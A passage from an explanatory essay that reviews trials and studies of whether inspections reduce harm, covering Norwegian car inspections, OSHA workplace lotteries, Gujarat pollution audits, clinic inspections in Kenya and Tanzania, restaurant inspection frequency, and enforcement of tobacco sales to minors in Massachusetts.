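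Roadside checks may have had a larger effect through deterrence. A driver who might be stopped on any journey has a reason to replace a bald tyre now instead of waiting for a scheduled inspection. If deterrence kept most of the dangerous cars in reasonable order, periodic inspections would have had only minor defects left to find, and these rarely cause crashes. The trial cannot test this, because officials were equally likely to stop cars in all three groups.

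Fosser therefore estimated the effect of adding periodic inspection to a system that already had frequent roadside checks. The result is quite informative for a government that wants to replace a yearly test with roadside checks, but it is much weaker evidence for one that wants to abolish the only check its cars get.

### Owners who knew their group and cars that missed inspection

The trial was not blinded, so owners could know whether their car had been inspected. Partly for this reason, Martín-delosReyes and colleagues give it only 2 out of 5 points on the Jadad scale, which scores randomisation, blinding and the reporting of dropouts. The scale was designed for medical trials, in which researchers can give one group a dummy pill. Car inspections have no equivalent, so an inspection trial loses the two points for blinding however well the researchers run it.

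Blinding would also have removed part of what the trial was meant to test. Under a real inspection law, owners may repair the car beforehand or trust it too much afterwards because they know about the inspection, and the trial includes both reactions. This knowledge would distort the result if it changed which accidents owners reported, for example if those with a fresh certificate were more willing to make a claim, but there is no obvious reason why they would be. Many owners in the uninspected group may not have noticed anything unusual, since going several years without a summons was normal.

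Some cars in the inspected groups missed an inspection or were not inspected properly. According to Berger, Fosser thought these cars were too few and too random to bias the result. Missed inspections make the effect look smaller, roughly in proportion to their number. If a tenth of the cars missed theirs and inspection really reduced accidents by 5%, the trial would show a reduction of about 4.5%, so a large benefit would still be visible. The effect would shrink more if the owners who ignored the summons had the most dangerous cars. But those owners would probably ignore an ordinary inspection law too, so the trial may still be a fair guide to what a law achieves in practice.

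Three years is also a short time for owners to change their habits. Owners who expect an inspection every year for as long as they have a car might maintain it differently from owners who are summoned three times in a row, and the trial cannot measure how large that difference would be.

### Accidents missing from insurance records

Insurance records miss some accidents, because an owner may not report a small crash in order to protect a no-claims bonus. Olesen and colleagues also point out that some owners have no insurance for damage to their own cars. If such an owner slides into a ditch without hitting anybody, there is no claim to make, so the accident does not appear in the records. This probably happens most often with old, cheap cars.

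Random assignment should have spread these owners evenly across the groups, so the missing accidents make the trial less precise but don't favour one group over another. They would matter more if inspection mainly prevented single-car crashes, which is possible because worn tyres and bad brakes can send a car off the road. According to Berger, Fosser tested whether the gaps in the records affected his results and found no significant effect. Coverage was also fairly good. The four insurers in the trial had 80–90% of the market, according to Olesen and colleagues, while the single insurer in the 2007 study had about 30%.

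Fosser calculated accidents per car per day, so a car stopped counting once its owner scrapped it. This leaves out any benefit to owners who replaced a failing car with a safer one, because the replacement was not in the trial. If inspection pushed the worst cars off the road, their removal alone should have lowered the inspected group's accident rate, but the rate was not detectably lower.

### Cars from the 1970s

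All the cars in the trial were about 7 to 11 years old. Newer cars have fewer defects, so inspecting them would probably prevent even fewer crashes. The trial does not rule out a larger effect in cars that are 15 or 20 years old, which are more worn and may belong to owners with less money for repairs.

These cars were also designed in the 1970s or earlier, and vehicles have improved a great deal since then. The result is therefore less relevant to modern cars, but this does not suggest that inspection is more useful now. Cars in 1986 probably had more defects to find than cars of the same age have today, yet the trial detected no benefit. Olesen and colleagues later found no overall link between inspection and crash risk in Danish cars between 2009 and 2017, and no particular effect in cars more than ten years old.

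### What Norway did next

Toward the end of the trial, Norwegian researchers began looking for a better way to choose cars for inspection. They stopped 5,000 cars at random in traffic and sent them to the nearest inspection hall. They compared each car's condition with vehicle register data, such as the car's age and model and the owner's age and sex, and wrote a preliminary computer program to pick out the cars most likely to have defects. Such a program finds more defects per inspection, though not necessarily the ones that cause crashes.

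In June 1991, however, the European Community required its members to introduce periodic inspection of ordinary cars. That September Norway, which was not a member, sent the United Nations in Geneva its government's eight-page paper, *Effect of periodic inspection of vehicles on road traffic accident risk* (1991). But a treaty gave Norway access to the European market, and after 1995 the country introduced inspections every two years from a car's fourth year. According to the English-language news site newsinenglish.no, Lasse Fridstrøm, head of the institute where Fosser had worked, later told the newspaper Aftenposten that "we already knew" the new inspections would do little to reduce accident risk. The site also reports that the institute's researchers would rather inspect only cars more than 12 years old.

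Fosser's result supports Fridstrøm as long as roadside checks remain common, but they may have become much rarer. In *Unroadworthy Cars on Norwegian Roads*, the news site MojaNorwegia reports that officials stopped nearly 46,000 cars and vans in 2025, compared with 285,000 roadside checks in 1989, though the two counts may not cover the same kinds of vehicle. Officials banned around 8,000 of the vehicles they stopped in 2025 from driving further, but they may have chosen to stop the ones that looked worst. If frequent roadside checks kept uninspected cars safe in the 1980s, abolishing periodic inspection in Norway today could do more harm than the trial suggests.

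## Randomised inspections of workplaces and factories

The strongest evidence that inspection reduces harm comes from workplaces. This is because a large workplace has far more injuries in a year than a car has crashes, and safety agencies have sometimes chosen by lottery where to send inspectors. American inspectors visited workplaces drawn at random from dangerous industries, and Norwegian inspectors visited each home-care service once. Only the checks in the Indian state of Gujarat were periodic. Many polluting factories there must have a yearly audit, and in a separate experiment some factories were also guaranteed at least one government inspection a year.

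### Fewer injuries in California

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, inspected randomly chosen workplaces in dangerous industries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that had not been chosen. Injuries at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group, and their cost fell by 26%.

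The researchers matched each inspected firm with one in the same industry and region that had gone at least two years without an inspection. If several firms qualified, they chose the one closest in size, so they might have paired an inspected sawmill of 40 workers with an uninspected one of 45. Every firm had a single site and at least ten employees. The researchers then compared how injuries changed over time in the two groups. If injuries fell by 3% at the uninspected firms and by 12% at the inspected ones, they would attribute roughly 9 percentage points of the fall to inspection. This assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without inspection, which is plausible because their trends were similar beforehand.

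Levine (2012) described the study as a randomised controlled trial in testimony to Congress, but the US Department of Labor classed it as non-experimental in its review. The researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA randomly selected firms, so they could not compare the firms it selected with those it did not. Cal/OSHA may even have selected some of the comparison firms but not inspected them, because inspectors had some discretion. The department rated the causal evidence as moderate.

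The lottery still solves the problem of regression to the mean, because it is no more likely to pick a firm after an unusually bad year than after a good one.

The confidence intervals are wide, at about 2% to 16% for the fall in injuries and about 8% to 40% for the fall in costs. These percentages assume that the figures in the paper's abstract, −0.177 to −0.021 for injuries and −0.513 to −0.083 for costs, are logarithms. They appear to be, because the middle of each range matches the headline percentage only after conversion. Costs may have fallen more than injuries because inspection mainly prevented severe injuries, but a few very expensive claims can also change the total a lot.

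An interval this wide implies that the study could reliably detect only a fall of at least 10% to 11%, by the method applied earlier to the Norwegian car trial. In a study of this size, an estimated fall is statistically significant only if it is above about 7.5%. If the true fall were 5%, any significant estimate would therefore exaggerate it, so the 9.4% estimate, taken alone, may be too high.

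Under-reporting could have distorted the result in either direction. Most earlier researchers counted injuries from the logs that employers must keep for OSHA. Inspectors often find gaps in these logs and order employers to fill them, so injuries can seem to rise after an inspection when only the records have improved. Levine gives the example of the late 1980s, when OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records and very large factories then reported injury rates more than twice as high as before. The Californian researchers used workers' compensation claims instead, because an inspection does not change the incentives for recording them.

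The researchers did not measure compliance, so the study links inspections to fewer injuries but does not show the mechanism. Levine suggests that employers may have corrected the violations, learned something from the inspector or become more aware of safety. If awareness matters most, inspections could prevent injuries unrelated to the inspector's checklist, like those in the forklift passage described earlier. The benefit lasted at least five years, the longest period studied. A guard can stay on a machine for years, unlike repaired brakes, which wear out again.

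The researchers found no sign that inspections caused job losses or firm closures. Levine estimated very roughly that one inspection was worth $230,000 to society over five years, but he applied the 26% fall in insurance costs to all the costs of injury. Using the 9.4% fall in injuries instead gives about $86,000.

### A federal lottery among dangerous workplaces

Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, repeated this study with federal inspections and many more workplaces. They estimate that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries (those that kept someone away from work) over the next five years, a fall of 9%.

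This time the researchers had the lists from which OSHA chose workplaces to inspect. Every year OSHA surveyed between 60,000 and 80,000 workplaces with at least 40 employees in hazardous industries. It put the roughly 3,500 with the highest injury rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 or so on a secondary list. Each local office entered the number of workplaces it could inspect into OSHA's software, which picked that many at random. An office started on its secondary list only after it had at least tried to inspect every workplace on its primary list. Using the lists for 2001 to 2010, the researchers compared 6,977 cases in which the software had selected a workplace with 9,164 in which it had not. Some workplaces appear more than once.

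OSHA had chosen all of these workplaces for their high injury rates, so regression to the mean affected selected and unselected workplaces alike. (Another study compares workplaces just above and just below the injury rate that put them on a list.)

By the end of the fourth year after the lottery year, inspectors had visited 78% of the selected workplaces under this programme and 28% of the rest. The missed inspections in the first group and the later inspections in the second shrink the raw difference between the groups, as missed inspections did in the Norwegian car trial. Because the inspection rates differ by 50 percentage points, the effect of an actual inspection is about twice the raw difference.

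If 2.4 injuries are 9% of the total, a typical workplace in the study would otherwise have had about 27 serious injuries in five years. At the rate used earlier, about 0.05 accidents per car per year, it would take more than 100 cars to have that many accidents in the same time. This is a large part of why researchers can detect a 9% effect more easily in workplaces than in cars.

The injury counts are less reliable than those in the Californian study, because they came from employers' own reports to OSHA. Inspectors told managers that OSHA had chosen their workplace for its relatively high injury rate, so a manager could conclude that reporting fewer injuries would keep inspectors away. In an appendix, Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that inspection could either increase or reduce reporting. They concentrated on injuries that kept people away from work partly because employers report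 these more accurately. OSHA also audited a random sample of the reports and fined employers heavily for inaccurate ones. The Californian study found a similar fall using insurance claims, so underreporting is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

Johnson and colleagues also asked whether OSHA could have prevented more injuries by inspecting different workplaces. They used machine learning to predict how many injuries each workplace would have, and how many of them an inspection would prevent. These can differ because a very dangerous workplace may be hard to improve. They estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would prevent the most. Inspecting those with the most predicted injuries would have been almost as effective, and it is a much simpler rule. These estimates come from applying the predictions to past inspections,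 not from a trial of either rule. In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), the researchers recommended that OSHA adopt such methods.

Periodic inspections cover every workplace at the same interval, including those with few injuries to prevent. Each year, workplaces on the primary list had 12.8 injuries per 100 full-time workers that led to days off, restricted work or a transfer, compared with 2.3 in the private sector as a whole. Even if an inspection also reduced injuries by 9% at an average workplace, it would prevent less than a fifth as many as at a primary-list workplace of the same size.

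### Home-care services in Norway

In 2019 the Norwegian Labour Inspection Authority tested inspections in home care, where workers lift patients, work in awkward positions and are often under pressure, and many take sick leave for back pain or mental distress. *Effects of the Labor Inspection Authority's regulatory tools on physician-certified sick leave* (Garshol, Knardahl and colleagues, 2024) reports the cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigned whole municipalities instead of individual workers because an inspection affects everyone who works for the same service. Inspectors were due to visit the home-care services of 30 municipalities. Staff from another 31 had a half-day workshop with inspectors, and 35 municipalities had neither.

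The services had three weeks' notice. Inspectors visited their offices, not patients' homes, and used a checklist covering physical strain, work organisation and psychological pressures. They gave advice, and afterwards sent each service a report listing what it had to correct to avoid sanctions. The authority inspected 29 of the 30 municipalities and found breaches in 28, with an average of seven each (Johannessen, Knardahl and colleagues, 2022, *Do regulatory tools instigate measures to prevent work-related psychosocial and ergonomic risk factors?*).

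Managers' own answers suggest that they responded to the inspections. In the inspection group, 97% said they had recently improved the working environment or planned to, compared with 81% in the control group. Among the managers who said so, 77% in the inspection group mentioned identifying hazards and assessing risks, compared with 48% in the control group. The workshops produced no significant difference in either answer.

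However, an earlier paper from the same trial found no effect of inspections or workshops on a wide range of physical and psychological working conditions. Garshol and colleagues then found no significant effect on self-reported health or doctor-certified sick leave. Relative to the control group, sick leave fell somewhat for muscle and joint problems and rose for psychological problems, but chance could easily explain both changes.

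The trial was too imprecise to rule out that inspections halved sick leave or increased it by more than half. For every 100 days of sick leave in the control group, the inspection group had an estimated 89, with a confidence interval from 50 to 159. Only 42% of employees answered the first questionnaire, and 65% of those dropped out before the end. The sick-leave register had no such dropout, but the pandemic began within a year of the inspections, leaving managers less time to make improvements and putting staff under more strain.

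The lack of change in working conditions is more informative. In the Norwegian car trial, inspection improved the cars, but it was unclear whether defects cause enough crashes for this to reduce harm noticeably. In home care, the link between conditions and harm is probably stronger. Garshol and colleagues cite an estimate that physical and psychological factors at work account for 40% of lower back pain in Norway. But the inspections led to more plans and risk assessments without measurably changing the work. A manager can fit a guardrail in a day and an inspector can see it on the next visit, whereas reducing time pressure may take more staff, and the law sets no numerical limit for it. The researchers suggest that a single visit may have been too little.

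For now, this one trial is only weak evidence against the findings on injuries. In *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health*, Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues (2026) pooled studies from richer countries and found 25% fewer injuries at inspected workplaces, with an interval from 3% to 43%. Most of those studies were not randomised, and confounding may explain why their average reduction is so much larger than the 9% from the two American lotteries.

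### More inspections of polluting factories

An experiment in Gujarat measured both compliance and pollution. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 factories. It can close a factory, cut off its electricity and water or make it install new equipment, but it has too few inspectors to visit every factory as often as the rules require. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with the board to provide the missing inspections to some factories and not others.

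According to a summary by the research centre J-PAL, also titled *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, the experiment covered 960 factories, of which 481 were randomly assigned to the treatment group. Each treatment factory was guaranteed an inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year on average. The guaranteed first visit made this the closest of the government-inspection experiments to a periodic scheme. Board officials could not choose which factories got these extra visits, though they could still carry out other inspections at any factory they liked.

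In the 2014 version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues report that the board was more than twice as likely to inspect a factory in the treatment group, and more than twice as likely to cite it for a violation. But the board did not find more extreme polluters (factories that emitted at least five times the legal limit) or impose more of its costly penalties. Compliance rose only slightly, and average pollution did not fall significantly.

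A small rise in compliance can leave pollution almost unchanged. If the limit is 150 units, a factory that cuts its pollution from 160 to 145 becomes compliant by removing only 15 units, while one that cuts from 900 to 450 removes 30 times as much and still breaks the law. An inspectorate that counted compliant factories would rate the first result higher, although the second is much better for people who live nearby.

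### Auditors whom the factories paid

Gujarat's more polluting factories also needed a yearly environmental audit, which the state's High Court introduced in 1996 because inspections did not seem to be working. Each factory hired and paid a private firm, whose staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution and sent the results to the board. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit a factory for more than three years in a row and could lose their certificate for false reports.

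The audit reports were nearly worthless in practice. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit would typically have cost about 40,000 at the textile factories that made up most of the sample. Many auditors apparently skipped some of the measurements.

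The researchers sent independent engineers to measure the same pollutants soon after the auditors. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors reported 93% of factories as within the limit, and 73% of all factories as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The engineers found 59% of factories over the limit. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. An auditor who reported accurately would have lost customers to one willing to report false readings.

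The experiment changed these incentives for 233 factories and left another 240 under the old system. For two years, the researchers assigned auditors to the treated factories at random, so a factory could no longer choose its own auditor. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Engineers rechecked a random 20% of the readings without notice. In the second year, the most accurate auditors, judged against the engineers' readings, earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

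False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some firms audited factories under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the factories where the new rules applied, so the fall was not due to better auditors joining the scheme.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, the researchers had every factory measured again and found average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between factories. For organic matter in waste water that received no further treatment, it was 203 milligrams per litre, so a fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. The fall was mainly in water pollution, while air pollution fell by a smaller amount that was not statistically significant.

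A few very dirty factories in the control group account for part of this result. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks the fall to 0.11 standard deviations and makes it barely significant. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping the readings, because other samples from the same factories were also far above average and the factories had records of violations.

Compliance rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The dirtiest factories had cut their pollution the most but were still over the limit. The compliance rate was again a poor guide to harm, but this time it understated the policy's benefit.

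### Why honest reports worked better than extra visits

Both experiments involved the same regulator, in the same state, at about the same time. The results differ partly because the board saves its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. In the year before the audit experiment, it had cut off the electricity or water of about a tenth of the factories in the sample. A factory slightly over the limit could expect little more than a warning, so extra visits gave it little reason to spend money on cleaner equipment.

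The board's discretion also matters, because its officials normally chose which factories to inspect. Duflo and colleagues estimate that half of the factories had less than one inspection a year, while those that the board expected to be dirtiest might have ten. The extra random visits therefore went mostly to factories that officials had good reason to inspect rarely. In the researchers' model of how the board and the factories behave, inspections that officials chose themselves reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This is evidence against inspecting every factory equally often, although it comes from a model fitted to the experiment, not a direct comparison of the two policies.

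Honest audits made a difference at the dirtiest factories even though officials already visited them often, probably because officials were often wrong about which factories were dirtiest. Duflo and colleagues found that the board had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Under the old system, a factory polluting at ten times the limit could buy a report that placed it just below the limit. Once it could no longer do so, it risked losing its electricity, and cleaning up became the cheaper choice.

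The experiment tested the audit reforms as a package, so it does not show which part a government should copy. Paying auditors for accuracy may have mattered, because the pollution they reported jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. The parts probably also depend on each other. A factory could bribe a well-paid auditor whom nobody rechecks, and rechecking would do less good if factories could still choose the most lenient audit firm.

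Penalties may also help explain why random inspections reduced injuries in the United States but did not reduce pollution in Gujarat. OSHA typically fines employers for the violations it finds, not only the extreme ones. Employers also pay for injuries through insurance claims, lost production and the training of replacements, so a manager who learns about a hazard has a reason to remove it even without a fine. A textile factory that pollutes a river mostly harms other people, so it may have no reason to stop unless it expects a penalty.

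Car owners in many places choose and pay the garage that inspects their car, which gives garages the same reason to be lenient as Gujarat's auditors had. Assigning garages at random and rechecking some of the cars would probably make the results more accurate. The effect on crashes would depend on how many of them are caused by vehicle defects. In Gujarat, by contrast, the auditors were hiding pollution, which was the harm the law was meant to prevent.

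## Controlled experiments on clinics, restaurants and tobacco sellers

Inspectors of clinics and restaurants check sinks, needles and fridges because they cannot measure harm directly, as a pollution inspector can at a chimney or drain. Patients and diners fall ill later and somewhere else. Most researchers who have run experiments on these inspections also measured only compliance with the checklist or an outcome one step beyond it. A study of tobacco sales in Massachusetts went further and measured whether teenagers smoked less once shops obeyed the law.

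### Clinics in Kenya

Kenya's health inspectors used to visit about 4% of clinics and hospitals a year, usually after a complaint or a serious incident. In 2016 the government adopted regular inspections. *Randomized Regulation* (Bedoya, Das and Dolinger, 2022) reports a trial of the new system in three counties. Inspectors scored each facility on a 471-item checklist and used the score to schedule their next visit. Facilities that scored 11–40% had three months to improve, and those that scored 41–60% had six months. Inspectors would not return for two years to facilities that scored above 75%. They recommended immediate closure for facilities that scored below 10% or had no valid licence.

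The researchers sorted 1,348 facilities into 273 local markets and randomly assigned each market to one of three groups. They randomised markets rather than individual clinics because when a clinic closes, its patients go to others nearby. In 90 markets, inspectors visited the facilities. In another 96, they visited and also posted a letter grade on the wall, as some cities do with restaurants. The remaining 87 markets had no routine inspections.

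The research team then scored the facilities itself, three to eight months after the inspections ended. Facilities in the uninspected markets scored 35.5% on average, and those in the inspected markets scored 5.2 points more. The posted grades made no difference. Clinics improved their buildings, equipment and supplies more than their display of standard instructions, even though printing instructions and pinning them up was the cheapest way to gain points.

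Inspections increased visits to public clinics in the inspected markets by 19%, while the fall at private clinics was too small to be statistically significant. The average clinic's charge per visit rose by 24%, but the increase was at clinics with few patients, so the average patient paid about the same. The researchers found no sign that poor people stopped seeking care. The government closed 24% of the private facilities in the inspected markets at some point, most of them unlicensed. Many soon reopened without a licence, and new unlicensed clinics replaced others, so at the end of the trial unlicensed clinics had about as many patients in inspected markets as elsewhere.

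The trial did not measure harm. Bedoya and colleagues assume that a higher score leads to fewer infections and deaths. Kenyan death records could not test this assumption, because they do not link deaths to clinics and the World Health Organization estimates that 45% of deaths in Kenya went unregistered in 2021. A larger trial would hardly help, because even a very small effect could justify the inspections. At a value of $50,000 per life, saving nine lives in eight million visits would cover their cost. The researchers calculate that detecting an effect that small would take more than a billion patients in each group.

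The trial's closest measure of harm was whether staff took the proper precautions against infection, which observers recorded in 19,178 interactions between staff and patients. Before the trial, staff gave injections and drew blood safely 87% of the time but cleaned their hands on only 2% of the occasions that called for it. Inspections did not significantly change how often staff took the proper precautions. A clinic can satisfy an inspector by buying soap and a basin while its nurses go on working as before. However, the trial was short. Because of delays, only 6% of the facilities went through the full cycle of three inspections. Scores had risen most where inspections started earliest.

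### Certified clinics and undercover patients in Tanzania

King, Powell-Jackson and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of a multifaceted intervention to improve clinical quality of care*, examined more closely whether better scores lead to better care. They studied SafeCare, a certification scheme for clinics and hospitals in poorer countries. Because the scheme is voluntary, it does not penalize facilities that score badly.

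The trial began with 237 private and church-run facilities in Tanzania. Assessors scored all of them against 170 standards. A random half then received an improvement plan, visits from a mentor, training and the chance to apply for a loan, while the others received only their scores. Because both groups were assessed, the trial tests whether it is useful to help clinics meet standards, rather than to inspect them.

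About two years later, the facilities that had received help scored 55.2% and the others 50.8%. The researchers also measured care in two ways. In the first, observers watched staff at work and found that they took the right precaution against infection on 56.9% of occasions in the facilities that had received help and 54.7% in the others. The difference was not quite statistically significant until the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex and the type of precaution.

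The trial also used standardised patients, healthy fieldworkers trained to describe the symptoms of a particular illness without revealing who they were. They made 909 visits, presenting with illnesses that included asthma and tuberculosis. Staff managed 27.0% of these cases correctly at the facilities that had received help and 29.2% at the others. The confidence interval runs from 8.6 points worse to 3.1 points better, so the trial rules out all but a small improvement. It did not measure patients' health, but sending home somebody who describes the symptoms of tuberculosis is a much more direct risk to health than keeping poor records.

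One reason for the disappointing result may be that scores rose so little. Facilities received an average of three of the five planned mentoring visits, and only two facilities took out a loan. Nearly all facilities in both groups had a government inspection during the trial and feared closure if they did badly. This may be partly why scores in the comparison group rose by 8.7 points without any help.

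The standards may also have little to do with how staff treat patients. When King and colleagues pooled the two groups, facilities at higher SafeCare levels managed the standardised patients somewhat better (a correlation of about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match) but took no better precautions against infection.

Bedoya and colleagues point out that comparable Kenyan facilities gained twice as many points at less than a twentieth of the cost per facility. If the two checklists are similar enough to compare, the threat of sanctions raised scores more cheaply than help did. Neither trial found that staff treated patients much differently.

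### The Cochrane review of inspections in health care

Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, has reviewed this question. The latest version of its review, *External inspection of compliance with standards for improved healthcare outcomes* (Flodgren, Gonçalves‐Bradley and Pomey, December 2016), looked for randomised trials and several kinds of controlled or before-and-after study, but found only two studies that qualified. The 2011 version also included two, according to SUPPORT Summaries (2016).

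*A systematic review of hospital accreditation* describes both studies. One was a randomised trial of accreditation in 20 public hospitals in South Africa. King and colleagues cite what appears to be the same trial, in which accreditation raised hospitals' accreditation scores but changed almost nothing else. The other study followed rates of MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, in English hospitals before and after a programme of infection inspections. MRSA infection is a harm the inspections targeted, but hospitals usually respond to an infection problem in many ways at once, so inspection may not explain a change in the trend.

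Flodgren and colleagues concluded that they could not say whether inspection works. The Kenyan and Tanzanian trials appeared later, and an update that included them would have much better evidence on compliance but hardly any more on patients' health.

Observational evidence from England is also discouraging. *Association between regulator inspection and ratings on primary care prescribing*, which covers 2014 to 2019, found no overall link between inspections of family doctors and the quality of their prescribing. After inspection, prescribing quality changed in different directions at practices with different ratings, and the changes cancelled out. The paper also cites research that found no clinically significant fall in adverse events after hospital inspections.

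### Restaurants in Hamilton, Ontario

The restaurant experiment compared inspection frequencies and had no uninspected group. In *Restaurant Inspection Frequency and Food Safety Compliance*, Newbold, McKeary and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned high-risk food premises in Hamilton to three, four or five inspections a year. The city's food-safety rules and training stayed the same. The researchers found no significant difference in compliance between the three groups.

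The researchers did not measure illness. But if compliance really was the same in all three groups, there is little reason to expect that the extra visits prevented any food poisoning, unless they improved something the inspectors did not record.

Every restaurant in the trial expected a visit at least once every four months or so, so the result does not show that restaurants would be just as clean without inspectors. Visits that often may be enough to deter most violations. The fourth and fifth visits would then add little, much as yearly inspections may have added little to frequent roadside checks in Norway. *State Health Agency Workforce Shortages and Implications for Public Health* (2013), a case study of restaurant inspections in Louisiana, reports that Newbold and colleagues still thought inspections were important for teaching food workers how to prevent illness. It also reports that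 one Colorado county lacked the staff for even two inspections a year. For a department that short of staff, the useful comparison would be between one visit and none.

*Restaurant inspection frequency* describes a later Canadian trial that came closer to this. From 2012 to 2014, the trial compared one routine inspection a year with two at restaurants with poor records. Its researchers also used the number of critical hazards as an intermediate outcome in place of illness. Illness would be very hard to use because most people with food poisoning never see a doctor, and those who do can seldom prove which meal caused it.

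### Shops that sell tobacco to teenagers

Tobacco sales are easier to study because researchers can ask large numbers of teenagers whether they smoke. Smoking undoubtedly causes disease, so although the diseases may take decades to appear, a fall in teenage smoking would be good evidence of less harm later.

Rigotti and colleagues (1997) spent two years comparing six communities in Massachusetts. Three began to enforce the law against selling tobacco to minors, and three similar communities did not. Every six months, minors working for the researchers tried to buy tobacco from every vendor in all six. Once a year, the researchers also gave high-school students an anonymous questionnaire. Students returned 22,021 questionnaires over the three years, a response rate of 84%.

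At the start, 32% of the 487 vendors refused to sell tobacco to the young testers. By the end, 82% refused in the communities with enforcement, compared with 45% in the others. Few inspection programmes have produced such a large difference in compliance.

Students under 18 nevertheless reported only a small drop in their ability to buy tobacco. They did not use it any less, and neither result differed significantly between the communities with and without enforcement.

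The number of students makes the study look more precise than it was. Each survey covered about 3,700 students in each group. If 30% of them smoked, the typical error in comparing how smoking changed in the two groups would be

√(4 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 3,700) ≈ 1.5 percentage points

and the smallest detectable effect would be 2.8 times that, or about 4 points. This is about a seventh of all the smokers. The true figure was larger, because students in the same town influence each other and there were only three towns in each group. The study could therefore have missed a modest benefit. But a programme that more than halves illegal sales might have been expected to do much more than that, and use did not fall at all.

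The researchers matched the communities but did not randomly assign them to enforcement, so confounding is also possible. Another factor could have hidden a real benefit by raising smoking in the towns with enforcement or lowering it in the others. With so few towns, this could happen if, for example, a new group of students at one school took up smoking.

### Substitution

The usual explanation for this result is substitution, meaning that people who lose one source of something get it from another. Teenagers in Massachusetts had two obvious alternatives, shops that still broke the law and people who could get tobacco for them.

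The six communities had about 80 vendors each. If 18% of the vendors in a typical town still sold to minors, that left about 15, and a teenager needs only one. Students also know better than the testers which shops will sell to them. A survey and focus groups with 68 teenage smokers found that teenage clerks were a major source for smokers of high-school age. These clerks sold to others their own age, stole tobacco and helped friends steal it. Such a clerk may refuse a tester he has never met but sell to a classmate, so the shop passes the test and still supplies students.

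Many teenagers can get cigarettes without buying them from a shop themselves. The same young smokers said beginners got them mainly from parents and friends. Younger teenagers who could no longer steal enough from their parents asked strangers to buy for them, and older ones relied on friends who had turned 18. Selling to an 18-year-old is legal, so inspecting shops cannot stop the buyer from passing the cigarettes on.

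Research by Rimpelä and Rainio, described in the National Academies' *Public Health Implications of Raising the Minimum Age of Legal Access* (2015), provides direct evidence that this kind of supply can grow. After the minimum age for buying tobacco rose, teenagers bought less from shops and got more from relatives, friends and strangers. In 1999, 18-year-olds bought tobacco for friends more often than 18-year-olds did in the 1970s. Substitution was not complete, because more teenagers said tobacco was difficult to buy.

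Substitution weakens inspection only where people want what the inspector is trying to prevent. Smokers who can't buy cigarettes at one shop try the next, and in Kenya patients who wanted cheap care nearby kept unlicensed clinics in business. Few drivers want bad brakes, so those whose brakes are repaired don't look for another dangerous car. Repairing a defect removes its share of the harm in the simple model described earlier, but closing off one source of tobacco reduces smoking only to the extent that smokers can't get tobacco elsewhere.

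### Does compliance have to pass a threshold?

Another explanation, from supporters of enforcement, is that 82% compliance was not enough because smoking falls only once nearly every shop refuses to sell.

Some arithmetic shows why this could be true. Suppose a teenager tries five shops, and each decides independently whether to sell. At 45% compliance, the chance that all five refuse is 0.45^5, or about 2%, so the teenager succeeds 98% of the time. The chance of success is still 63% at 82% compliance, but falls to 23% at 95% and about 5% at 99%. The large improvement from 45% to 82% therefore leaves the teenager likely to succeed, while the smaller one from 82% to 95% makes success unlikely. Access falls along a curve, with no threshold at which it suddenly stops. The calculation also underestimates access, because teenagers who know which shops sell don't choose at random.

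The Synar Amendment, a federal law of the 1990s, required states to bring illegal tobacco sales to minors below 20% of attempts. The three Massachusetts communities had met that target, but Rigotti and colleagues warned that it might not be strict enough to reduce smoking. Their tests may also have overstated compliance. Another Massachusetts study found that shops sold more readily to older buyers within the 13–17 age range, so a town that sends in young testers will seem more compliant than it is.

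Some places with enforcement have had better results. *Do Reductions in Access Influence Youth Smoking?*, a set of lecture slides from DePaul University, lists a study by DiFranza, Carlson and Caisse in which the share of students who called themselves smokers fell from 22.8% to 15.8% two years after enforcement began. In a study by Hinds, regular tobacco use fell from 22% to 14% among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose from 31% to 35% among those aged 16 and 17. Older teenagers have more friends who can buy legally, which would explain the difference. Both studies, however, only compared tobacco use before and after enforcement. The slides also list a comparison by Forster and colleagues, in which enforcement reduced daily smoking by 4.7% relative to control cities. According to Public Health Law Research, a programme at Temple University, Stead and Lancaster reviewed 27 studies and found that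 most reported either less youth smoking or less easy access to tobacco. These two outcomes are very different, because teenagers can find tobacco harder to get and still smoke as much.

The most ambitious claim for enforcement is an estimate by DiFranza and two colleagues, based on national figures, that each 1% increase in compliance reduced daily smoking among tenth-graders, who are about 15 or 16, by 2%. Between 1997 and 2003, compliance improved in 49 states and daily smoking in this age group fell from 18.0% to 8.9%. The analysis took into account changes in cigarette prices, indoor smoking bans and anti-tobacco advertising, but states that took enforcement seriously may also have differed in unmeasured ways.

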